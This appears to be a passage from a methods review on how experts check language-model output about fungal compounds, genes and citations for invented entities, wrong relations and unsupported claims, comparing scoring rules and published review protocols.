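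Looser matching would cause other errors. Hamed and colleagues give "seizures" and "febrile convulsion" as an example of an everyday term and its specialist counterpart, but a febrile convulsion is a seizure caused by fever, and many seizures have other causes. Treating the two terms as the same would turn a true statement about seizures in general into a false one about febrile convulsions.

Newer systems have made progress on this problem. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that retrieves likely records from an ontology and has a language model choose among them by comparing their names, synonyms and definitions. If the search and the model disagree about closely related concepts, the program also uses the concepts' positions in the ontology's hierarchy. It found the right record for 94% of 767 species names and 87% of 13,390 phrases describing symptoms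 and other observable traits.

Accuracy still depended on wording, falling from 99.9% when a phrase was identical to a term in the ontology to 58% when the two had no words in common. These figures measure how often the program finds the right record for a real concept. A reviewer checking entities also needs to know whether the program would reject an invented one, which the figures don't measure.

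### Why identifiers and shared abstracts are weak evidence

Most of ChatGPT's terms were real, but Hamed and colleagues found that the identifiers it gave for them were often invalid or redundant. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) divides normalisation into five steps, from spotting a term in the text to attaching its identifier, and describes the last step as particularly prone to failure. For example, *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the right identifier for only 8% of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of clinical traits.

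Most of these codes are arbitrary, so a model cannot work one out from the term's meaning and has to have memorised it. *From Memorization to Generalization* supports this explanation. After further training to link gene symbols with proteins, a model could handle pairs it had not seen, because the symbols often resemble the names, but models trained on the arbitrary codes of two ontologies could not. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*, a review, also warns of plausible codes that do not exist. Reviewers should therefore take identifiers from the database and ignore any the model supplies.

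A real name with a valid identifier does not show that the stated relation is correct. Three sample records from Hamed and colleagues contain the diseases breast cancer, asthma and hypercholesterolaemia, and the drugs carbamazepine, zidovudine and fluoxetine. All six names are real and would pass an ontology check, but the drugs are mainly for epilepsy, HIV and depression, and none is a standard treatment for any of the three diseases.

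Hamed and colleagues tested the relations by searching PubMed abstracts. They counted a pair of terms as verified if at least one abstract contained both. Using abstracts from 2020 to 2024, they verified 90% of disease-drug pairs, 89% of disease-gene pairs, and 62% of disease-symptom pairs.

However, two names can appear in the same abstract for many reasons. The abstract may report that a drug failed to treat a disease, or that patients with the disease were taking the drug for something else. The invented sentence "Fumitremorgin C is not produced by *Aspergillus terreus*" contains both names and would count as support for BioGPT's false claim. Common terms also appear together by chance more often as the collection of abstracts grows, which may partly explain why more pairs passed in the most recent period than in earlier ones.

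The method can also miss true relations. The link between hypertensive heart disease and losartan, a drug for high blood pressure, had very little support in the abstracts, although other publications support it. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the meaning of the associations and that an unverified pair is not necessarily false. A shared abstract is mainly useful for finding a relevant paper, which the expert still has to read to see how the two entities are related.

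### Invented entities in newer models

The best recent models are good at recognising invented species names when a prompt asks about them directly. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models from 2023 to 2025 on 200 made-up bacteria, such as "*Mycobacterium ferrum*", a real genus with an invented second word. The prompt asked the models to rate how much they knew about each species and to answer "NA" if the name was not real. Across all models, 33.6% of responses treated an invented species as real. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 2.5% for GPT-5, but 92% for a small Llama model.

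These rates come from a favourable test, because the prompt raised the possibility that the species did not exist. A model writing a description from scratch gets no such warning, and a model that can recognise a false name when asked may still produce one.

A cited paper is also an entity, and a reviewer can check in a database whether it exists. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that did not appear in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

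Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. The rates may be lower for models released after May 2026, when the newest model in the test came out, and for models that can search the web. The prompts also pressed the models for a specific reference, and 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated one, so models might make up references less often in ordinary use. The rates also can't be applied directly to fungi or compounds.

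A further 12% of the responses gave the title of a real paper but no identifier that led to it. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the cardiovascular system, but the PubMed identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Both the title and the identifier were real, so a reviewer who checked each one separately would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer has to open the PubMed record and compare its title with the one the model gave.

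## Why a wrong entity stops the review of the relation

An expert who rejects an output at the entity check does not review the rest of it, partly because naming the wrong fungus makes the claim about production false. But a description usually contains other claims, and the error does not make all of them false.

The notation *r(e1, e2)* helps to distinguish the relation *r* from the entities *e1* and *e2* that it links. In Task 2 of the 2024 protocol, the prompt supplies the compound *e1* and the relation "is produced by" or a close equivalent, and the model has to supply the fungus *e2*.

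### Three ways to get the second entity wrong

The name may refer to nothing, like BioGPT's "Ergoderma lucidum", so the expert has no pair of entities to look up. The expert could call the claim false, because a fungus that does not exist cannot produce ergosterol, or impossible to assess, because no source mentions such a fungus.

Published error classifications differ on whether to separate invented statements from unverifiable ones. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, call a statement "invented" if a reviewer can establish that one of its core entities does not exist, and "unverifiable" if it states a fact that web searches neither support nor contradict. *HAD* (2025) places invented entities in a class of fabrications defined as unverifiable. *FRED* (2025), which covers financial text, merges "invented" into "unverifiable"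 on the grounds that "invented" lacks clear criteria.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search label each name, date or citation as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They then counted anything with either of the last two labels as a hallucination.

Reviewers can make this distinction for fungi because MycoBank keeps a register of names. If a name is missing from both MycoBank and the literature, "false" is a reasonable verdict. If the name could be too new for the register, or the organism belongs to a group without a good register, "cannot be assessed" is more accurate. The output fails the protocol either way, so the choice does not change pass rates, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a model invents fungi or confuses real ones.

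An invented name can also spoil the sentences that follow it. *PFME* (2024) separates errors that a small edit can fix from errors in a sentence's premise, which need more than a small edit. Replacing "Ergoderma" with "Ganoderma" makes BioGPT's sentence true. But a hypothetical follow-up such as "*Ergoderma lucidum* was first collected in Japan" presupposes that the fungus exists, and the reviewer can't know what the correct version would be.

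In a simpler case, the fungus is real but does not produce the compound. BioGPT wrote that *Aspergillus terreus* produces fumitremorgin C, which is false, although *Aspergillus fumigatus* does produce it. A weaker claim, that some *Aspergillus* species produces the compound, would have been true.

Finally, the name may be ambiguous. The expert then has to normalise it before giving a verdict, but only if the possible readings lead to different verdicts. *Myrothecium verrucaria* is a correct answer for verrucarin A under its old or new name, so the expert can give a verdict immediately. *Myrothecium* alone is harder, because only some of the species that used to belong to the genus are documented producers.

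The compound's name can be ambiguous too. Dalinova, Chisty and colleagues (2020), in *Isolation and Bioactivity of Secondary Metabolites from Solid Culture of the Fungus*, re-examined alternethanoxins A and B, which earlier papers had reported from *Alternaria sonchi*. They identified the compounds as moniliphenone and pinselin, both already known from other fungi. As with renamed fungi, a search for "alternethanoxin B" alone would miss relevant papers, such as those on the *Penicillium* and *Aspergillus* species that produce pinselin.

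### What STEP 2A tests

The results of Wysocka and colleagues show that STEP 2A already tests the relation between the fungus and the compound. The name "entity check" and their flow chart, which labels this step as the factuality of entity 2, wrongly suggest that the expert examines the fungus first and the relation afterwards.

The expert cannot tell from the name alone whether a fungus is the right answer. *Aspergillus niger*, for example, is a real fungus with a valid name, and the dataset lists it as the producer of flavasperone, with six references. Some of the models also named it as the producer of verrucarin A, which was wrong. A fungus passes STEP 2A only if it produces the compound in the prompt, which means that *r(e1, e2)* is true.

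When an output fails STEP 2A, the expert has already judged its central relation and skips STEP 2B, the check of the remaining details. The details that failed in ChatGPT's answers were mainly the year of discovery or isolation, the discoverer's name and the class of the compound.

When the fungus is wrong, it follows logically that the claim about production is false. Whether the expert should still check the year, the class or the biological activity is a separate decision about how to review.

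### The claims in the chloromonilicin text

BioGPT-large's text attributing chloromonilicin to *Streptomyces* shows how much of a text can still be right when it names the wrong producer. The bacteria it mentions as the compound's targets belong to the Gram-positive group, one of two into which a standard staining test divides most bacteria. The output then reached its length limit partway through a sentence about the compound's structure.

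Dalinova and colleagues provide the evidence to check most of it. They put small amounts of chloromonilicin on paper discs and measured whether microbes grew around them. Less than 0.5 micrograms per disc was enough to inhibit *Bacillus subtilis*, a Gram-positive bacterium, and the antibiotic ampicillin gave a similar result. One microgram inhibited *Candida tropicalis*, a yeast, which is a fungus. Their table of known producers lists three organisms, all fungi.

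| Claim | Does it depend on the producer? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chloromonilicin is an antibiotic | No | Supported |
| It is new | No | Too vague to check without a date |
| A strain of *Streptomyces* produces it | It names the producer | False |
| It is active against Gram-positive bacteria | No | Supported |
| It is active against fungi | No | Supported |

Results from one bacterium and one yeast are weak evidence for claims about whole groups of organisms, but the claims are at least partly right. They are about the compound, which kills or inhibits the same microbes whatever organism made it. Naming the wrong producer therefore makes one claim false but doesn't affect the others.

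By contrast, a reviewer could have rejected a claim about the producer itself without looking anything up. If BioGPT-large had added that the strain came from soil, for example, it would have been describing a *Streptomyces* strain that, as far as anyone has reported, does not make this compound.

An error about the compound (*e1*) makes more of a description wrong than an error about the fungus (*e2*), because nearly every sentence is about the compound. When models described conidiogenone as the process of spore formation, hardly any of the text could be true of conidiogenone. The dependence argument is therefore a much stronger reason to stop the review after an error about the compound than after one about the fungus.

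The dataset is missing some biological activities as well as some producers. Wysocka and colleagues list chloromonilicin among the five compounds without antibiotic activity, presumably because ChEBI had not recorded that role. A reviewer who relied on that entry would have marked three true claims as false.

BioGPT-large wrote this text for Task 1, where it failed the factuality check. In Task 2, a text like it would have failed STEP 2A, since *Streptomyces* is not a fungus. In both tasks, the rule is stricter than logic requires, because it discards claims that the error does not affect.

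### All-or-nothing and claim-by-claim scoring

The better justification for stopping is the way the protocol scores an output. Suppose that an output *y* contains *n* claims, and let *v(c)* be 1 if a source supports claim *c* and 0 if not. The all-or-nothing score is the product of these values:

*A(y)* = *v(c1)* × *v(c2)* × … × *v(cn)*

A false claim counts as zero and makes the whole product zero, so once the expert has found one, further checking cannot change the verdict. Under all-or-nothing scoring, this is true whether or not the claims depend on each other.

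The claim-by-claim score is their average:

*S(y)* = (*v(c1)* + *v(c2)* + … + *v(cn)*) / *n*

Here, one false claim only shows that the score is between 0 and (*n* − 1)/*n*. The expert has to check every other claim to find the exact score, so the review cannot stop at the first error.

The chloromonilicin text scores 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. Under claim-by-claim scoring, it scores 3 out of 4, or 75%, if the reviewer leaves out the vague claim that the compound is new. If that claim stays in and counts as unsupported, the score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If the reviewer also treats "active against Gram-positive bacteria and fungi" as one claim instead of two, it falls to 2 out of 4, or 50%.

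These scores differ only because the reviewer divides the same text differently. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn of this problem in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors. The rules for splitting a text and leaving out uncheckable statements determine the denominator, so scores from different rules are not directly comparable.

All-or-nothing scoring has its own problem with length, because longer texts fail more often even when their individual claims are just as reliable. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, a text with four claims would pass about 81% of the time and a text with twenty claims about 36% of the time. Mishra and colleagues found at least one error in 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses to questions that called for factual knowledge, but this figure alone does not show how many errors a typical response contained.

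The choice of score depends on how the text will be used. Belikova and Rykov consider a single verdict per response suitable for comparing models and filtering outputs, though it doesn't show where an error is or how much of the response it affects. A laboratory that wants to copy descriptions into a database unedited needs this kind of verdict, because one false producer is enough to mislead a later user. A curator who plans to correct the descriptions needs the claim-by-claim results, as does a developer who wants to know what a model gets wrong.

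The share of correct claims can also mislead when reported alone, because it normally gives every claim the same weight. An output that names the wrong fungus could score 75% and still be useless to someone who asked which organism makes chloromonilicin. Reporting the verdict on the central relation separately from the share of remaining claims that are correct would be more informative. The protocol partly does this by giving separate pass rates for STEP 2A and STEP 2B, although STEP 2B is all-or-nothing and covers only the outputs that named a correct fungus.

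### The precedent in relation extraction

Relation extraction is the task of having a program list the relations stated in a text. Long before the 2024 protocol, researchers in this field had to decide whether a relation counts as correct if one of its entities is wrong. They usually count it as incorrect. According to *Techniques for Jointly Extracting Entities and Relations* (2021), a survey of the field, an extracted relation is correct only if both entities and the relation type match the reference.

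There are looser versions, however. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, describe three, all of which require the right type of relation:

- Strict scoring requires the program to mark exactly the right words for each entity and give each entity the right type, such as "drug" or "person".
- Boundaries scoring requires exactly the right words but ignores the type.
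- Relaxed scoring accepts an entity of several words if the program gives at least one of them the right type.

These differences are large enough to distort comparisons. Taillé and colleagues found several papers that compared their own boundaries scores with other papers' strict scores. They estimate that this mistake overstates performance by about 5% on ACE05, a widely used set of annotated texts.

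Another looser rule is useful for long documents, which may refer to the same entity by several names. *A sequence-to-sequence approach for document-level relation extraction* (2022) reports both a strict score and a relaxed one that accepts an entity if more than half of its mentions match the reference.

In relation extraction, the text contains the full name, so a program that marks only part of it has still found the right place. But relaxed scoring of generated fungal names would have the same flaw as word overlap, because it would give *Aspergillus terreus* credit for the word it shares with *Aspergillus fumigatus*.

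Strict scoring also helps explain why programs usually score lower for relations than for entities. Taillé and colleagues collected published F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. On SciERC, a set of 500 scientific abstracts, one system scored 70.3 for entities and 50.8 for relations, even under boundaries scoring. On a set of texts about adverse drug effects, another system scored 89.6 for entities and 85.8 for relations under strict scoring. A program has more ways to fail at a relation because it must find two entities and work out how they are linked.

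This precedent supports the verdict at STEP 2A but not the decision to stop there. If a program extracts one relation with a wrong entity, it loses credit for that relation, but the evaluation still counts all the others in the document. Under the same practice, a reviewer of the chloromonilicin text would reject the *Streptomyces* claim and still score the claims about bacteria and fungi.

### Entity errors and relation errors

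Researchers have drawn up more detailed classifications to find out what kinds of error a model makes. As Belikova and Rykov describe it, FRANK, a classification published in 2021 for summaries, has three groups of errors. The first covers errors in what a sentence states, and separates a wrong entity from a wrong predicate and a wrong circumstance, such as a time or place. The second covers faulty links between sentences, and the third covers content that is not in the source or is too ungrammatical to check.

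Mishra and colleagues adapted this approach to text that a model writes without a source. Besides invented and unverifiable statements, their classification has these categories:

- An entity error is one that changing a single entity would correct.
- A relation error is a wrong verb, preposition or adjective linking the entities.
- A contradictory sentence conflicts with the evidence as a whole, so that changing a phrase would not help.
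- A subjective statement presents an opinion as if it were generally valid.

Twenty students annotated about 600 responses from ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2. Entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors they found. Relation errors were rare, at 4.7% of ChatGPT's errors and 2.8% of the larger Llama 2 model's.

We cannot conclude that models seldom state false relations. "Fumitremorgin C is produced by *Aspergillus terreus*" is an entity error under this definition because changing the fungus corrects it, even though the fungus is real. Many of the entity errors are probably like this. Changing the verb to "is not produced by" would also make the sentence true, so it could be classed as a relation error instead.

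The label therefore depends on which correction the reviewer has in mind. In Task 2 the correction is rarely in doubt, because the prompt fixes the compound and the relation, so only the fungus can change. In free text, reviewers have to guess what the model should have written. This may be one reason the students agreed on whether a sentence contained an error 75.1% of the time, but on the exact type only 60.3% of the time.

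Language models also have difficulty with this distinction. Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) used GPT-4 to insert errors into biographical sentences for *HalluVerse25*. In one relation error, the tide of war turned "with Japan" instead of "against Japan". Native speakers checked the results, and several models then classified each error by comparing the original and altered sentences. The best of them, GPT-4o, often mistook errors that affected a whole sentence for entity errors.

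Obeso and colleagues chose to label entities instead of claims partly because a name has a clear beginning and end, so a program can flag it while the model is still writing. They argue that this catches most factual errors because incorrect claims typically contain an invented or misused entity. But their annotations sometimes cover longer phrases, such as one about a man's residence in San Diego, in which it is hard to tell which words are the entity.

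Belikova and Rykov compared many error classifications and found that a category in one often corresponds to parts of several categories in another, depending on the task and the evidence available to annotators. They also point out that a single yes/no label does not distinguish between a wrong entity, a contradiction, an unsupported addition and a faulty inference. The 2024 protocol is slightly more informative because it records whether a Task 2 output failed on the producer or on the remaining details.

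A text can also contain several types of error at once. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from a small language model, therefore labels each wrong passage in an answer separately. Its annotators classed 58.9% of these passages as contradicting the facts and 11.1% as fabrications. This suggests that reviewers will find false statements about real entities more often than invented entities, although the proportions could well differ for English text about obscure compounds.

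### Right entities in a false relation

A wrong *e2* makes the stated relation false, but the relation can also be false when the names are correct. For example, BioGPT wrote that aphidicolin inhibits the enzymes DNA polymerase alpha and beta but not gamma. The statement is right about alpha and gamma, but according to the experts' note, aphidicolin has no effect on DNA polymerase beta. Checking the names would not have found this error, because aphidicolin and all three enzymes exist.

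Two entities can also have a real relation that differs from the one in the text. Dalinova and colleagues showed that chloromonilicin inhibits *Candida tropicalis*. A search for the two names in the invented sentence "*Candida tropicalis* produces chloromonilicin" would lead to their paper, although the fungus is a target of the compound and not its source.

Programs also make mistakes about relations even when given the right entities. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, tested several ways of using language models to classify the relation between two entities in papers on language technology. The best macro F1, an average that gives every type of relation equal weight, was 0.74 out of 1 for abstracts and 0.70 for full texts. Classifying relations differs from writing a description from memory, so these scores are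 not error rates for generated text.

This is not a serious weakness in the original protocol, because in STEP 2A the expert checks whether the fungus produces the compound. The risk is greater when someone adapts the protocol to another subject. Wysocka and colleagues suggest using it for relations such as "A inhibits B" and "A activates B". If a reviewer reads "entity check" literally and checks only whether B is a real protein with some connection to A, the sentence "A activates B" will pass even when A inhibits B. The instructions for STEP 2A should therefore state the whole relation, including its direction, and require a source that supports it.

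## Checking the rest of the description against the literature

If the named fungus is right, the expert does the description check (STEP 2B), which covers everything else in the output. Of the 249 Task 2 outputs that reached this check, 154 passed and 95 failed. In Task 1, 94 of the 295 definitions that reached the expert passed as a whole.

At this stage, Wysocka and colleagues ask the expert only whether the whole text is factual, and let the expert decide how to check. Teams that reviewed other generated texts have published more detailed instructions, which can help with that decision.

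### Splitting the text and searching for evidence

The expert first splits the text into claims that can be true or false separately. For example, ChatGPT's definition of myriocin stated that the compound was first isolated from the fungus *Myriococcum albomyces* in 1994. This sentence contains three claims: the fungus produces myriocin, the fungus was the first known source, and the isolation took place in 1994. An expert who looks up the sentence as a whole may find a paper on myriocin from this fungus and mark the sentence correct without checking the year.

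Experts cannot check some sentences against the literature, such as those that report the results of an unidentified experiment. BioGPT-large correctly described myriocin as an inhibitor of the enzyme serine palmitoyltransferase, but then began to report results from such an experiment. The reviewers marked this output as factual, so they presumably ignored that part.

In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) had four scientists check GPT-4's explanations of what groups of human genes have in common, and gave them an order for the search. For a simple statement about one gene, the reviewers looked first in NCBI Gene, a public database, and saved the address of any entry that confirmed it. If the database did not settle it, they searched PubMed for the gene's name with a keyword, as in "TP53 cell cycle". When a paragraph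 covered several genes, they looked for a review article. They called a statement unverified if about ten minutes of searching turned up no evidence.

The same order works for compounds. A reviewer can check a formula quickly in a chemical database, but usually needs papers to check claims about producers, effects and history. One of ChatGPT's four definitions of aphidicolin gave the molecule 18 carbon, 28 hydrogen and 2 oxygen atoms, but the correct formula is C₂₀H₃₄O₄. The reviewers failed the definition, and the wrong formula was the only fault they noted.

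The expert should search under all of a compound's names, since myriocin, for example, may appear in papers as thermozymocidin or ISP-1. Wikipedia is a poor source for checking ChatGPT's claims, because ChatGPT's answers closely resembled Wikipedia's style for seven of the ten compounds. If the model had learned an error from a Wikipedia article, that article would appear to confirm it.

### When was myriocin first isolated?

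The reviewers marked ChatGPT's myriocin definition as factual, but the year in it is wrong. According to *Sphingolipid biosynthesis in man and microbes*, researchers first isolated the compound in 1972, from *Myriococcum albomyces* and *Mycelia sterilia*, and later isolated it again from *Isaria sinclairii*. *Evolution, structure and function of the putative biosynthetic gene cluster* reports that the early finds came from searches for antifungal compounds, and the later one from a search for drugs that suppress the immune system. The researchers in that later search named their compound ISP-1, and it turned out to be myriocin.

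A checker could still find support for 1994. *Identification and determination of myriocin in Isaria cicadae and its allies* reports that a Professor Fujita first extracted myriocin in that year, from *Isaria sinclairii*. That extraction was probably the discovery of ISP-1, which the paper treats as the discovery of myriocin. *A Review Discussing Synthesis and Translational Studies of Medicinal Agents* also names *Isaria sinclairii* as the first source. These papers are split two to two on which fungus came first, so counting them would not settle the question.

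ChatGPT's sentence doesn't match either account, because it combines the fungus from the 1972 discovery with the year from the later one. An expert who checked the fungus in one paper and the year in another could find support for both and still pass a false sentence, so the evidence has to support the claims together.

GPT-4's definition of myriocin has a similar fault. It presents *Isaria sinclairii* as a species of *Mycelia sterilia*, but the papers on the compound's history list the two as separate sources. The reviewers marked this definition as factual too.

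Reviewers need a policy for conflicts like this, and it should depend on the kind of claim. If the claim is that something first happened in 1994, a single report of it from 1972 is enough to refute the claim, even if many later papers repeat the wrong year, so the expert should look for the oldest report.

A later discovery can disprove a claim that something occurs only in one place. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of a 1985 paper that found a human protein called GBP only in the fluid inside cells. Later researchers found such proteins in other parts of the cell.

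Neither rule helps when two studies measure the same thing and get opposite results. Skarlinski and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which bowel cancer patients lived longer if their tumours contained more of the protein LEF1, and a 2011 study that found the reverse. A generated text that reports only one of these results as fact has a source to support it, but an expert who knows both studies should mark the claim as disputed.

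### How minor errors change the results

Wysocka and colleagues call a wrong date of first isolation a minor hallucination, but under their rule an output with any factual error fails. They seem to have applied this rule in Task 2, where wrong years, discoverers and compound classes were among the main reasons ChatGPT's descriptions failed. GPT-4's descriptions failed mainly because of wrong years and incorrect synonyms for the fungus. By that standard, the myriocin definition should have failed too. The reviewers may have overlooked the year, found a paper that gives 1994, or decided that the error didn't matter.

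Changing that one verdict would lower ChatGPT's count of factual definitions in Task 1 only from 23 to 22 out of 40. The treatment of minor errors could make a bigger difference in Task 2. The table shows how many outputs from each model except GPT-2 passed the remaining checks in that task.

| Model | Named a correct fungus | Passed the description check | Passed the specificity check |
|---|---|---|---|
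| GPT-4 | 56 | 48 (86%) | 48 |
| ChatGPT | 49 | 35 (71%) | 35 |
| BioGPT-large | 44 | 18 (41%) | 14 |
| Llama 2-70B | 31 | 14 (45%) | 14 |
| GPT-3 | 26 | 15 (58%) | 15 |
| BioGPT | 15 | 10 (67%) | 2 |
| Llama 2-13B | 14 | 8 (57%) | 4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 7 | 2 (29%) | 2 |
| GPT-neo | 4 | 2 (50%) | 0 |
| Bloom | 3 | 2 (67%) | 2 |

If all 14 of ChatGPT's failures at the description check had been minor, a more lenient rule would have raised its total from 35 to 49. GPT-4's total would have risen from 48 to at most 56, so its lead could have narrowed from 13 outputs to 7. The true effect would be smaller, because some of ChatGPT's failures were errors about the compound's class. Class is part of the compound's description, so these errors are major by the study's definition.

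The wording of the prompt probably matters too. When the prompt used "originally isolated from", ChatGPT named a correct fungus for six of the ten compounds, but only one of the descriptions passed. Asking about a compound's original isolation prompts ChatGPT to give a year and a discoverer, which it often got wrong. The count of one pass needs some caution. Wysocka and colleagues list this as ChatGPT's best prompt for the description check, but the model averaged more than three passes per prompt, so its best prompt can't have had only one.

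The published reasons for failure cover only ChatGPT and GPT-4, which account for 22 of the 95 failures. BioGPT-large had the most, with 26. It tended to leave out discoverers and years when it lacked the information, so many of its descriptions must have failed for other reasons, which the study doesn't give. The study therefore doesn't show that most of the 95 failures were harmless slips about dates.

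GPT-4's pass rate is more impressive than it looks, because its texts passed about twice as often as BioGPT-large's even though they could be much longer. But Wysocka and colleagues report a lack of factual knowledge in 56% of its Task 2 outputs. That figure seems to count all 62 outputs that did not pass the description check, including 23 that had already failed the first screen. Under their own definition of a hallucination, only the other 39 of the 110 outputs count, or 35%.

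Whether a wrong year matters depends on the reader. A laboratory that wants to avoid rediscovering myriocin needs to know that someone has already described it, which is clear from either year, but a historian of antibiotics may care mainly about the date. Reviewers should agree on a list of minor errors before they start, then report the pass rate both with and without those errors counted.

### Contradicted or not found

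Under the 2024 protocol, an expert gives the same verdict to contradicted claims and to claims for which they found no source. BioGPT's claim about aphidicolin and DNA polymerase beta is clearly contradicted, since the experts cite a source for their correction.

Other verdicts are harder to interpret. BioGPT also wrote that chloromonilicin inhibits the fungus *Fusarium oxysporum*. The experts noted that it does not, but cited no source. They made similar notes about several fungi that, in their judgement, do not produce the compound in question. Scientists rarely publish which compounds a fungus fails to make, so the experts probably searched for a positive report and found none. "Not found" would describe that result better, and a later paper could still report that the fungus makes the compound.

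Hu and colleagues used the cautious label "unverified" for such cases. Their reviewers checked 403 sentences about 20 groups of genes and counted a sentence as verified only if they found evidence for every fact in it. By this standard, 354 (88%) passed. The version of GPT-4 they used dates from late 2023, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the 49 failures still show that one label can cover a wide range of cases.

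Hu and colleagues attributed 15 of the failures to GPT-4 assigning a gene the wrong function. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that the gene WDTC1 helps regulate cell division and cell death, whereas the literature links it to fat cell formation and obesity. The literature is good evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't quite contradict GPT-4's claim, because a gene can have more than one function.

The other 34 were speculation. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the gene REN "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes" (the movement of materials around the cell in small sacs), which the reviewers could not verify. A claim with "may" in it is almost impossible to refute, so if reviewers failed only contradicted claims, a model could pass by hedging everything. Failing unsupported speculation, as Hu and colleagues did, prevents this. But reviewers should still record it separately from false statements,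 since a researcher might want to test it.

### True claims with the wrong citation

The compound study did not ask the models for references, but many newer systems supply them. Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, designed a review for text that cites references. They built WikiCrow, a program that retrieves papers and writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes.

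The researchers mixed passages from WikiCrow with passages from Wikipedia articles on the same genes. They removed the original formatting and replaced the references with random numbers to hide where each passage came from. Four experts then judged whether each passage cited published literature and whether its information was correct according to that literature.

Because of the second question, a true statement fails if the source it cites doesn't support it. A statement also fails if the citation leads to a database that readers would have to search and interpret for themselves. One failing sentence fails the whole passage. The experts accepted uncited background that a biology undergraduate would know. They set aside sentences with no biological content and passages they couldn't judge because a source was inaccessible.

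After these exclusions, 171 WikiCrow passages remained. The experts found that 142 (83.0%) were supported by their citations, 6 (3.5%) had no citation, and 23 (13.5%) had a citation that did not support them. The experts agreed on 31 of the 40 passages that more than one of them graded.

The FutureHouse researchers then sorted the 23 unsupported passages themselves. They classed 12 as reasoning errors, 10 as attribution errors and one as true but trivial. In a typical attribution error, the information is probably in another paper that the article cites, but the reference is in the wrong place. The error rate is 17% if every passage that its cited source doesn't support counts as an error, but 7% if only reasoning errors count. The reasoning error category includes contradictions, overstatements and claims that none of the cited sources support.

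Only 61.5% of the Wikipedia passages were cited and supported, so people also write a good deal of text that fails this strict test. A laboratory that requires full support for every sentence a language model writes should find out how its own staff's summaries would do on the same test.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the sentences were true before they checked the citations. After the reviewers had judged the 403 sentences, a separate program based on GPT-4 suggested 489 citations for them. The title or abstract clearly supported the statement in 383 cases (78%). The reviewers did not systematically read the full papers, so some of the other 106 citations may be sound. A reviewer cannot treat a poor citation as proof that a sentence is false, because a true sentence can be given a poor citation.

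### What to do when the expert is unsure

A more recent review, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), evaluated a system of the same name that analyses data, searches the literature and writes research reports. The system cites either a paper or its own code for every statement. Experts judged 102 statements from three reports without access to those sources, so they had to find their own evidence or repeat the analysis. This tests whether a claim is true independently of its citation, whereas the WikiCrow review tested whether the citation supports the claim.

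The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements from the literature and 57.9% (11 of 19) for interpretations that combined the two. The last two percentages are based on few statements.

The experts also followed different rules for each type of statement. They searched for papers to check a literature statement, but for an interpretation they had to assume the supplied context was correct and judge only whether the conclusion was reasonable. The low figure for interpretations therefore means that Kosmos often drew conclusions its results didn't justify, but we can't tell from it how often those conclusions conflict with the literature.

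The labels were "supported", "refuted" and "unsure". For literature statements, the instructions define "refuted" as not supported by the literature, so the label again covers both claims that the literature contradicts and claims for which the expert found nothing. If part of a statement was obviously wrong, the expert had to mark the whole statement as refuted. If some parts had support and others were inconclusive, the expert could mark it as supported. Hu and colleagues would have failed such a statement because they required evidence for every fact.

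Mitchener and colleagues read each "unsure" response to see whether the expert had been unable to do the analysis or the statement was unclear. If the statement was unclear, they reworded it or added information and asked the expert to choose between "supported" and "refuted".

Giving reviewers clarification makes sense when a sentence lost its context when it was taken out of a report. But a reader of the original report does not get the clarification, so the final score may overstate how clear the text was. The procedure also leaves no room for the real possibility that the evidence is too weak to decide. It would be better to record reviewers' answers both before and after clarification.

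Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did keep an "inconclusive" verdict when they audited three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation. They compared each result with results from randomly chosen genes, and classed one hypothesis as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false. The uncertain hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict the return of prostate cancer. The set beat about 98% of random sets on one measure, but on another about 37% of random sets did at least as well.

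Nusrat and Nusrat tested the hypothesis that cells whose DNA repair genes are more active respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage, and called it false. They found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, and 75.6% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. But they had data from only four cell lines, too few to rule out a real effect, so "not supported" would have been fairer than "refuted".

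The reviews of published claims differ in what they count as one item and in what they do when support is missing:

| Review | Item the experts judged | If they found no support | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wysocka and colleagues, Task 2 | Everything apart from the named fungus | Not factual | 154 of 249 (62%) |
| Hu and colleagues | One sentence | Unverified | 354 of 403 (88%) |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | A passage with its citations | Incorrect as cited, even if true | 142 of 171 (83%) |
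| Mitchener and colleagues, literature statements | One statement without its citation | Refuted, or unsure if the literature was inconclusive | 23 of 28 (82%) |

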